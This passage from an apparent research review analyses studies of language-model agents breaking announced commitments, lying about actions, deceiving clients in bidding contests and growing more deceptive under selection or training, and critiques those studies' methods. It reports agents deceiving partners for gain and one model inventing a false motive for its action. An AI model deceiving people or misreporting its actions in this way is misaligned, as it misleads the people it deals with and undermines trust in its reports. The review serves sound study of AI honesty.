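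Some results fit neither self-interest nor indifference. In the El Farol game, going to a bar has a payoff of 10 if fewer than half the group go and −5 otherwise, while staying home has a payoff of 0. With three agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced in every scenario. In half of them, breaking its word would have lowered its payoff if the others had kept theirs.

Shi and colleagues also found that models took 72.9% of their chances to gain by breaking a promise when this didn't harm the group, but only 38.4% when it did. The gap suggests some restraint, but part of it comes from the games' incentives. In the weakest-link game, an agent that has promised too much effort can often gain by dropping below the rest of the group, but it gains more by matching the lowest effort among the others, which harms nobody, so even a completely selfish agent would pass up the harmful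 break. In the public goods game and the Diner's Dilemma, every profitable break harms the group. The published rates for groups of three imply that models took about 67% and 70% of their chances in those two games.

GPT-5.1 then read the explanation for each broken promise and rated how far the model that broke it acknowledged doing so. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking occurs without stated awareness. By their count, the explanation didn't mention the announcement at all in 49.6% of 20,428 cases. The figure was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. Since the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", a model might leave out the announcement because it was irrelevant to which action had the highest payoff.

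### Announcements that the agents chose

*When Agents Lie* let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick choose their own announcements in the same six games. Five agents played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each set-up 20 times. When all five agents used the same model, they broke their word at these rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
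| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

How often a model keeps its promises in one game is a poor guide to how often it will in another. Llama kept its word about nine times in ten in the fishing game and almost never in the dinner-ordering game. Claude kept every promise in the weakest-link game, where all the agents do best by promising full effort and delivering it.

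Across the 18 combinations of model and game, in about 79% of the cases where an agent broke its word, it had already planned something other than what it announced. In the three combinations with the highest rates, this share was above 99%. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, at 4.5%. One volunteer is enough in that game, so an agent that hears another offer has a good reason to change its mind.

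The averages also don't show how much behavior changed between rounds. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their promises in the first round and 5% in the last, and Claude agents went from 100% to 8%. The payoffs show that the two groups became honest in different ways. Each agent starts with 5 tokens and the pool grows by half, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. In the last round, GPT-5.2 agents averaged 5.03, which means that they contributed about 0.06 tokens each and had become open defectors. Claude agents averaged 6.07, which means that they contributed about 2.1 tokens each. The rate of broken promises doesn't reveal this difference, because it fell by 92 percentage points in both groups.

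### Equal rates of broken promises, different payoffs

In the Diner's Dilemma, agents' honesty did not predict how well they cooperated. Llama and GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about equally often, but the Llama agents earned nearly the most that a group can earn, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned what selfish agents would have earned without talking.

| Model | Promises broken | Usual order | Average payoff | Average trust in each other (1–5) |
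|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 | 2.58 |

The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, as one would expect of selfish players from the theory of cheap talk. The Llama agents also broke their word, but they did so by cooperating, since they ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one. The Claude agents broke far fewer promises than either group, mostly because they openly said they would order the expensive dish, and they were no better off than the GPT-5.2 agents.

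The payoffs don't explain why an agent would hide a cooperative order. Llama may have misunderstood the announcement stage. *From Apology to Action* (2026) records similar confusion in a repeated game, where a Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation. Whatever the cause, the trust ratings reflected the broken promises rather than the benefits. Llama agents trusted each other less than any other group did, although their partners gave them what they wanted in nearly every round.

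### Winners and losers in mixed groups

The Llama agents' habit of ordering the cheap dish was safe only in groups made up entirely of Llama agents. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned an average of 0.82 and the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These payoffs are consistent with the other four agents always ordering the expensive dish. In that case, a lone agent that orders the cheap dish in a share p of rounds earns 2 − 3.8p, and each of the others earns 2 + 1.2p. That would mean Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

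Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models interpret announcements. In their account, Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, whereas the other two models treat them as non-binding. Announcing last made Llama's losses larger, which fits this account, since hearing everyone else first should help a sceptical agent. However, agents in all-Llama groups announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which is hard to reconcile with treating announcements as binding. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap dish, and do so less when others exploit it. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the other agents' actions the same and change only their announcements.

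The pattern is also less regular than the paper suggests. In its tables, two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 4.38, which is 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents earned. The text does not discuss this reversal. For El Farol, the text reports gaps below 0.40, but the tables show a lone Claude agent earning 7.40 while the four Llama agents it played with earned 0.04 each. Llama agents nearly always stayed at home in this game and earned almost nothing even without Claude. Claude took a seat they had left empty, so the gap is not a sign of exploitation.

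Shi and colleagues report that when Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, neither exploited the other. Both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 as the agents learned to predict each other, but everyone still earned 2.00.

### A false signaller in a stag hunt

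An otherwise honest group may also contain one agent that always lies. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested this in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* with a four-player stag hunt. Each player broadcasts one word, then chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3, and anyone who hunts stag without the full group gets 0. A player should therefore hunt stag if the probability that the other three will too is above 0.3.

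In this game, a hare hunter's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do, so T = P and Aumann's objection to such messages doesn't apply. In an earlier experiment cited by El Mir and colleagues, a one-word broadcast raised cooperation in this game from 0% to 96.7%. That is good evidence that language models can use talk to coordinate, but in this game they have little theoretical reason to doubt each other.

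For the same reason, the false signaller gains nothing by lying. It is a short script that always broadcasts "stag" and always hunts hare, and no model controls it. It earns 3 per round, while agents in groups without it averaged 8.0. The experiment therefore tests how listeners respond to sabotage. The complete absence of successful hunts in these groups is not a finding either, since one hare hunter is enough to prevent them. What the experiment does measure is how often the other agents kept hunting stag over five rounds:

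| Round | No false signaller | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% | 23% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| 4 | 86% | 27% | 30% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% | 33% |

El Mir and colleagues report that when one false signaller was present, the other agents still cooperated in half of their choices. That average includes the first round, before anyone could have noticed the betrayal. In later rounds, the rate was between 27% and 43%.

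In the main line-up, Mixtral and DeepSeek always switched to hare for good after a betrayal, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. Those that switched earned 2.42 per round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted. Hunting hare is the best response to a partner that will certainly do the same, so switching is more self-protection than selfishness, although El Mir and colleagues call the type that switches "defection-prone". Part of the difference between models might come from the set-up, because each model always had the same player number.

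Betrayal can also make other agents break their word. In one published example, Mixtral broadcast "commit" in the second round, reasoned that the scripted false signaller would probably hunt hare again, and hunted hare itself. A simple count of mismatches between signals and actions would put Mixtral in the same class as the scripted agent.

The wording of the prompt affected cooperation even without a false signaller. All four agents hunted stag in 5% of rounds when they knew they could see only their two neighbours' messages, but in every round when the software hid the rest without telling them. El Mir and colleagues attribute this difference to worry about what unseen players might do. However, the first prompt also asked agents to consider whether it was safe to cooperate, and the second left out the number of players. Even when agents could see every message, all four hunted stag in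 70% of rounds with the first style of prompt and 100% with the second, so the wording probably explains some of the effect.

### False statements about a choice already made

An agent cannot change its mind between sending a message and acting if it acts first. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had a model choose an action, then write a free message to the other player, who chose last. If the message named the wrong action, the model had made a false statement about what it had already done rather than broken a promise.

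Their main game was matching pennies, a game of pure conflict where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They also used three other games: a stag hunt, a game in which every payoff was 0, and a version of matching pennies in which the other player chose before the message arrived. The table gives the number of false statements in 144 trials for five of the eight models.

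| Model | Matching pennies | Stag hunt | All payoffs 0 | Other player chose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 |

The last two columns show how often a model misreports its action when it cannot gain by doing so. Llama 3 did this in 22% of trials when nothing was at stake, so much of its 49% rate in matching pennies may be error. GPT-4 Turbo made false statements in 16% of trials when it could gain from them and almost never otherwise, which is much better evidence that the incentive matters. Other tests of broken promises would benefit from a similar control.

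The stag hunt results bear most directly on honesty as cooperation. In 164 of the 172 false statements by all eight models, the model claimed the cooperative action but had chosen the safe one. Aumann's objection predicts lies in this direction, whereas random mistakes would have gone in both directions. Matching pennies has no cooperative outcome, so lying there shows only that a model can respond to an incentive to mislead.

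Taylor and Bergen suggest that better reasoning makes models more likely to deceive when they can gain from it, but their evidence is weak. They correlated models' scores on a mathematics test with three measures of how much more the models deceived when they could gain. Only one correlation was significant (r = 0.81, with seven models). Reminding models that lying is morally wrong reduced GPT-4 Turbo's false statements in matching pennies from 23 to 0, but Llama 3's only from 71 to 58.

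### Games in which the role requires lying

Many studies of deception by language models use hidden-role games. In Among Us, most players are Crewmates, who complete tasks on a spaceship, and a few are Impostors, who secretly eliminate Crewmates. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) write in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that Impostors "must deceive to survive". Because one team wins and the other loses, Impostors have no cooperative outcome to give up, and one that confessed would be playing badly. The Crewmates all want the same thing, so an honest Crewmate has not resisted any temptation to lie.

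These games measure how well models lie and how well they catch liars. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) studies Mafia, another such game, and rates how good the deception is by how often GPT-4 Turbo fails to identify the two mafia players from the transcript. The paper counts everything those players say as a lie because their role is deceptive. This definition is too broad even for a hidden-role game, where an Impostor may truthfully say which room it was in. *Telling FIBS* (2026) labels a player's role separately from the truth of each statement, and its data include Impostor statements that contain no falsehood. It leaves out statements that mislead without asserting anything false, the kind of deception a count of lies would miss.

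A high rate of lying by Impostors is therefore weak evidence about whether the same model would lie to a partner in a social dilemma. It does show that the model can lie, which matters because a model may look honest only because it can't lie convincingly.

### Evidence from later models

*From Apology to Action* includes GPT-5.5, a later model than those in these experiments. In one published exchange, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and both agents then cooperated. In another, a Claude agent proposed mutual cooperation and then defected while its partner cooperated. These are selected exchanges, so they don't show how often either model keeps its word.

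*Empty Commitments* (2026) covers a different failure, in which an agent promises something it has no means of doing, such as acting at a time when it will no longer be running. Because the agent had no way to keep the promise when it made it, breaking it doesn't show that the agent gave in to temptation.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) comes closer, because its agents first stated how firmly they would follow their rules and then faced pressure to break them. Versions of GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek expressed strong commitment in every run but broke the rules in between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs, so their stated commitment did not help predict which runs would break them. These rates are far below those in the games, but the situations differ too much for a comparison.

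### What the records can support

An announcement assigned by researchers is not a promise, but models can easily confuse the two. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that it had announced a catch of 0 fish, and it caught 5. It explained that "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had chosen the announcement, so Claude had invented a motive for something it never did. Many assigned announcements are also ones that no sensible agent would make. In the weakest-link game, an agent may be told that it has promised an effort of 5 while another has promised 0. If both keep their word, the first agent loses 10 and gains nothing.

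Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. The weakest-link results cast some doubt on this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of its assigned announcements and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of the announcements it chose itself. These are different models, so a proper test would use both kinds of announcement with the same model.

Written plans are not reliable records of intention either. The planning prompt in *When Agents Lie* asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the answers could differ. The agent then rereads its plan just before acting, so a match between plan and action could mean only that the model continues consistently from the text in front of it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may not reflect what goes on inside the model, and call their measure self-reported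 premeditation. Researchers could learn more by hiding the plan at the final stage, or replacing it with a different one, and checking whether the action changes.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of poker, distinguishes between an agent carrying out the decision it states and that decision following from its reasoning. An agent may do the first without the second. The first kind of consistency is enough to predict an action from a plan, but a researcher needs both to learn why the agent acted.

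Relying on one model as the judge adds another source of error. In an example from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Qwen3-30B announced a catch of 0 fish and then caught 5, but its explanation was that catching more than 0 would break its promise and that 0 was best. Because the action contradicts the explanation, this looks more like a faulty output than a broken promise. GPT-5.1, the judge, scored it as a case where the model mentions its announcement but doesn't acknowledge departing from it.

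Taylor and Bergen's labels show how much a second judge can matter. A person and GPT-4o mini only had to decide which of two actions, if either, a message referred to. They disagreed on 582 of 5,760 messages, or about 10%, and another person settled those cases. Judges would probably disagree more often when rating a model's awareness of its own deception on a five-point scale, because that task is much vaguer.

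## Letting language-model agents adapt and seeing what survives

A fixed test can show how often a model breaks its word, but not whether promise-breaking would spread if owners dropped the agents that earned little and copied the ones that earned a lot. Researchers have put language-model agents under this kind of pressure in two main ways. One is to define a few types of agent, measure what each earns against every other, and put the payoffs into the replicator equation, under which types that earn more than average become more common. The other is to let an agent review a contest and rewrite its own instructions before the next one. The first method, like the earlier population models, is limited to the types the researchers supply. The second allows new behaviour to appear, but it usually follows a single agent rather than a population.

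### Three characters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube assigned one model, Gemma-3-12B, three private types and measured the payoffs between them. They told the neutral type only to serve its own long-run interest. They told the benevolent type to care about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and not to deceive, but to defend its score against exploitation. They described the deceptive type as self-interested and let it mislead its opponent.

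Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of a noisy prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), with about a tenth of their actions reversed at random. Each pairing played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence per round. The researchers counted a lie when an agent promised to cooperate and then defected, or passed off a deliberate defection as an accident. The lie rates were 0% for benevolent agents, 1.1% for neutral ones and 84% for deceptive ones. The benevolent and deceptive rates mainly confirm that the model followed its prompts. The neutral rate is more informative because the neutral prompt didn't rule out lying.

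The table gives the row agent's average payoff per round:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The deceptive type earns the least in every column, so it earns the least against any mixture of opponents, and its share shrinks towards zero whatever the starting population. With equal shares of all three types, for example, deceptive agents average 1.59, neutral ones 1.91 and benevolent ones 1.97.

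Deceptive agents do badly because their partners stop cooperating. Given the noise, two agents that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 each, and two that always meant to defect would average 1.29. Pairs of deceptive agents got 1.45, close to the lower figure. A deceptive agent's message contained only 0.02 bits of information about its next action, compared with about half a bit for a message from a neutral or benevolent agent. Honest agents could use messages to recover from accidents. After a round of mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without.

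The benevolent type earns the most in every column, so it displaces the neutral type too. However, the population ends up worse off, because benevolent agents earn 1.90 with each other and neutral agents earn 2.33. The two types are in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 2.34, R = 2.33, P = 1.90 and S = 1.84, and the benevolent type is the defector. Benevolent agents never lied, but even with messages they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. They retaliated readily, and the noise in the game often gave them cause to.

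I would not put much weight on the benevolent type's win over the neutral one, since its lead against neutral opponents is only 0.01 points per round. That adds up to 4.5 points over the 450 rounds each pairing played. By comparison, two agents that move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation each gain 2 points in a single round. When the researchers resampled their games 2,000 times, a population of benevolent agents was stable in only 70% of the samples with messages.

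The paper doesn't specify whether the payoff table comes from the silent games or the ones with messages, but the payoffs fit only the games with messages. In the silent games, a neutral population was stable in 86% of samples and a deceptive one in 26%, whereas neither could be stable with the payoffs above. So the finding that deception dies out applies to agents that can send messages. Without messages, the deceptive type is a defector, and a population of defectors can sometimes keep other types out.

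### A shared resource that nobody can withhold

The same researchers obtained the opposite result in a public goods game. Four agents share an orchard, and in each round every agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste. The harvesters divide the apples, while cleaning earns nothing. Waste grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so at least two agents must clean to keep it from increasing. If too much waste builds up, the apples stop growing.

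One agent of one type joined three of another. The figures are payoffs per round, first in silence and then with public messages:

| Lone agent | The other three | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Benevolent | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 |
| Deceptive | Neutral | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 |
| Neutral | Benevolent | 4.03 → 1.50 | 1.72 → 2.39 |
| Benevolent | Deceptive | 1.86 → 0.79 | 2.64 → 3.32 |

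Without messages, a neutral agent took advantage of three benevolent ones about as much as a deceptive agent did. When the agents could send messages, the two types' behaviour diverged, and the neutral agent's payoff fell by more than half while the deceptive agent's nearly doubled. The deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the honest agents cleaned more often (71–78% of the time, up from 62–63% without messages). This kept the orchard productive. When the other three agents were benevolent, the group's total payoff rose from 10.18 to 11.27, but the deceptive agent's own payoff rose by more than that.

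The researchers did not run the replicator equation on this game. To invade while rare, a deceiver has to earn more than honest agents in groups without a deceiver, where most honest agents would be, and not just more than its own group-mates. It almost certainly would, because even if four honest agents equally shared 11.50, the highest total in any of these mixed groups, each would get only 2.9, far less than the deceiver's 7.13.

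*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* attributes the contrast to what a victim can do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can stop cooperating with a partner who cheated it and still cooperate with others. In the orchard, an agent that stops cleaning hurts everyone, including itself, and the deceiver still gets a share of whatever grows. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the deceiver going unnoticed, since the prompt listed each agent's recent actions and the honest agents could see who kept harvesting. But the two games also differ in group size, payoffs and wording. To isolate the effect of refusal, researchers could keep the orchard and let the group bar an agent from the harvest.

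### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, used the second method. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client chooses between them. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who could finish in 10 days but would charge at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so either can gain by lying.

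GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o, which can also see the bidders' true costs and abilities, counts their false claims. After a contest, the bidder learns whether it won, reflects on why, and rewrites its instructions. The table shows the results for six models before and after one such revision, when the prompt allowed them to misrepresent themselves:

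| Model | Contests won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.82 |
| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 3.58 → 3.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% | 3.40 → 3.72 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% | 3.42 → 3.84 |
| Kimi K2 | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% | 3.88 → 3.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% | 3.17 → 3.74 |

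Deception grew on most measures as the agents learned, and the share of statements that contained a falsehood rose for every model. The share of sessions with a lie had little room to rise, because nearly every session already contained one before the agents had learned anything. Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by refining their lies, but the models that added more false claims didn't consistently gain more wins. Qwen's win rate rose the most while its number of false claims fell slightly, and DeepSeek added the most false claims while its win rate gained the least.

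The starting win rates are also oddly low, since the average in a two-bidder contest should be 50%. The "before" figures match those from a separate test in which each agent made a single bid, and no model in that test won more than 12% of the time in either seat. Most of those contests apparently had no winner, although the client was instructed to name one. Ying and colleagues also ran five-turn debates, in which the two bidders' win rates add up to 100%. If the "after" figures come from debates of this kind, the change of format could explain much of the gain, even if the agents learned nothing.

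Another part of the study steered the revisions towards honesty or deception, using three models and ten scenarios. Agents steered towards honesty often won too, and Gemini won every contest. But the steering didn't make them honest, since Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session under honest guidance, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of lies. So this comparison can't show how well an honest bidder would do.

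The best evidence that deception helps bidders win comes from moving agents to new contracts. Bidders that had learned under deceptive guidance in one scenario then competed in nine others, and Gemini and Qwen won all of them. Under honest guidance, Qwen won 67%. This is to be expected, because the client is instructed to check whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A deceptive bidder can always make that promise, but an honest one can make it only when it can meet them. The honest guidance warned agents that getting caught would ruin their reputation, although nobody in the arena could catch them.

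### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable there

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. Deception would be stable in this arena if an honest bidder won less than half of its contests against a deceptive one, since two equally matched deceptive bidders each win half of their contests against each other.

The study doesn't measure this. The researchers had each agent revise its instructions only once, to avoid the complications of long-term drift. No agent died out, and none copied another. The claim may well be true in this arena, since a client that cannot check anything will tend to prefer the bidder who promises more. But that follows from how the client chooses, and would not tell us whether deception remains stable when clients can compare a promise with the finished work.

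The two bidders are also not in a social dilemma with each other. Only one can win each contract, so on average each wins half the time whether both lie or both tell the truth. Their lies harm the client, who is not part of the population. Honesty would become cooperation between bidders only if their lies eventually drove clients away and left fewer contracts for everyone.

### Training on what an audience prefers

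An agent can also adapt through changes to the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

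The trained models usually beat the originals, and usually made more false or harmful statements. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The model that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Misleading pitches rose 14.0% in the other model, from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, with a sales gain of 5.9 points.

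The relative increases look large partly because the starting rates were low. Qwen's sales pitches were misleading 0.91% of the time before training and 1.43% afterwards, a rise of 57%. On 1,024 products, that is about five more misleading pitches. Qwen also gained almost nothing in sales from this training (0.08 points), so the extra falsehoods can't have been a trade-off for higher sales. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% as the model gained 7.5 points. For Llama, the same training reduced disinformation from 7.8% to 5.5%.

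El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. So pressure to please an audience can make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of falsehood.

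Neither the readers nor the people in a follow-up test saw the original product description, so they couldn't penalise invented details. The people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to them, but the test didn't measure whether they would still have preferred those descriptions after learning which claims were false. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrication.

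### Populations that copy successful agents

A few studies apply selection to a whole population. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions answered arithmetic questions for money. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents never learned how the market paid and got no feedback.

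Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to profit. The other charged one unit per token of output (roughly a word or part of a word) and had no penalty for mistakes, so an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. Both populations started at 37% accuracy. After 25 rounds, accuracy was 94% in the first market and 10% in the second, where the surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

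These wrong answers were not lies, since the agents weren't trying to mislead anyone. But the experiment shows that if customers pay for something other than accuracy, reports can become unreliable without any agent choosing that outcome.

It also includes a control that the bidding study lacks, a third condition in which the researchers removed agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, presumably because the model that rewrote the instructions tended to add advice about working carefully. With ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. Without the control, one might have credited selection with all of the rise in that market. It is also unclear how much of the change in El and Zou's models came from selection, which they could have tested by comparing them with models trained on randomly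 chosen messages.

This problem also affects the best-known study of cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game over ten generations. A donor gives up some of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents never meet the same partner again, but donors can see how much the recipient gave last time, how much that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. The richest six agents survive each generation, and six new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

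Cooperation grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, barely changed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. Even with Claude, it rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those runs, first-generation donors gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial generosity, which would make the game resemble a stag hunt. Five runs are too few to locate that threshold. They also note that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so some of the growth may come from how Claude rewrites advice.

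Agents in the donor game had no opportunity to lie, because the software accurately reported everyone's past behaviour. Cooperation among Claude agents grew less when this record covered one round instead of three. If the agents had supplied the record themselves, their strategies would have depended on information that a selfish agent had reason to falsify.

Cooperation can collapse without deception as well. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted either selfish or public-spirited behaviour. They then let 512 simulated users copy the choices of users who earned more. Players sent no messages and saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round. The percentages give welfare as a share of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes:

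| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs half the group | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance, since some groups of four happen to consist entirely of public-spirited agents, which do well enough for others to copy them. A simpler reason also applies in the public goods game. The multiplier is 2 at both group sizes, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The larger group therefore faces a much harsher dilemma, in addition to the difficulty of keeping track of 63 other players.

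Selection can also favour agents that punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents played a version of the Diner's Dilemma and copied better earners by the Fermi rule. When the model had to decide for itself how much punishment reduced payoffs, agents that defected until someone punished them took over the population. When punishment reduced the target's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, cooperators who punished took over. The study was preliminary, with one run for each set-up. The model also followed its assigned strategies perfectly, so the results mostly matched what the older mathematical theory predicts for those strategies.

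### Refusing a deceiver and beating a rival

Deception seems to fail when its victims can both recognise a deceiver and refuse to deal with it. Victims could do both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the orchard, they could see who was harvesting but couldn't keep that agent from the apples. The bidding client and El and Zou's readers could choose someone else but couldn't tell which claims were false. The donor game suggests that being able to recognise and refuse deceivers is not enough to make cooperation grow, since its agents could do both and only one of three models made much use of these abilities.

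The direction also depends on whether agents gain by earning more, or by earning more than their partner. Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception became evolutionarily stable only in the second case. The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma with three characters allow a rough check of this with language models. Subtracting the partner's payoff from each agent's own gives:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
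|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | −0.14 | −0.50 |
| Deceptive | 0.14 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Benevolent | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |

Benevolent agents still win if all three types are present. In a population of only neutral and deceptive agents, the neutral agents earn more against both types with ordinary payoffs and drive out the deceptive ones. With relative payoffs, the deceptive agents drive out the neutral ones, because a deceptive agent gets 1.69 from a neutral partner while the partner gets only 1.55. Both get less than the 2.33 that two neutral agents each get together.

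This calculation assumes that the agents would behave the same way under either kind of scoring, and the margins are again small. Contests for a single contract or an audience's vote have relative scoring built in, because one bidder or writer can win only if the other loses. The studies in which agents appeared to win most easily by deceiving therefore had both a rival to beat and an audience that could not check the facts.

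## Changing the game so that honesty pays

Deceptive agents did best in settings where a lie earned more than the truth and nobody could do much about it. A designer who has no control over the agents may still be able to change those payoffs. Suppose a lie gains the sender g, others catch it with probability q, and a liar that they catch pays a fine F. Honesty is then the better choice if

$$qF > g$$

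In the report game, a sender gains 1 by misreporting, whatever the partner does. If the partner catches one lie in four and the fine is F, the expected fine for a lie is F/4, so telling the truth is the best reply when F is above 4. A fine of 4 is twice what an honest agent earns in a round with an honest partner. With a fine of 5, for example, lying to an honest partner earns 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 on average, and telling the truth earns 2. Against a liar, lying earns −1.25 on average and telling the truth earns −1.

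A designer can raise q, raise F or reduce g. The designer can also let agents choose their partners, so that a liar loses future business.

### More honest agents or more checking

Song and colleagues used the Deceiver's Game to test whether adding agents with fixed strategies, such as never lying, would make a population more honest. They fixed the strategy of some of their 900 agents and let the rest imitate better earners as before. They set the cost of deception at 0.4, which produces the cycle of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators when no agents are fixed. The table shows where each type of fixed agent had its strongest reported effect on the others.

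| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Fixed investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Fixed truth-tellers increased deception because they kept supplying deceivers with victims. Deceivers normally lose ground once truth-tellers become rare, but fixed truth-tellers never do. In a fully connected population, the payoffs show exactly when the cycle breaks. The difference between what a deceiver and an investigator earn is

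$$(0.1x_T - 0.15x_I) - (0.15x_D - 0.25x_T) = 0.5x_T - 0.15$$

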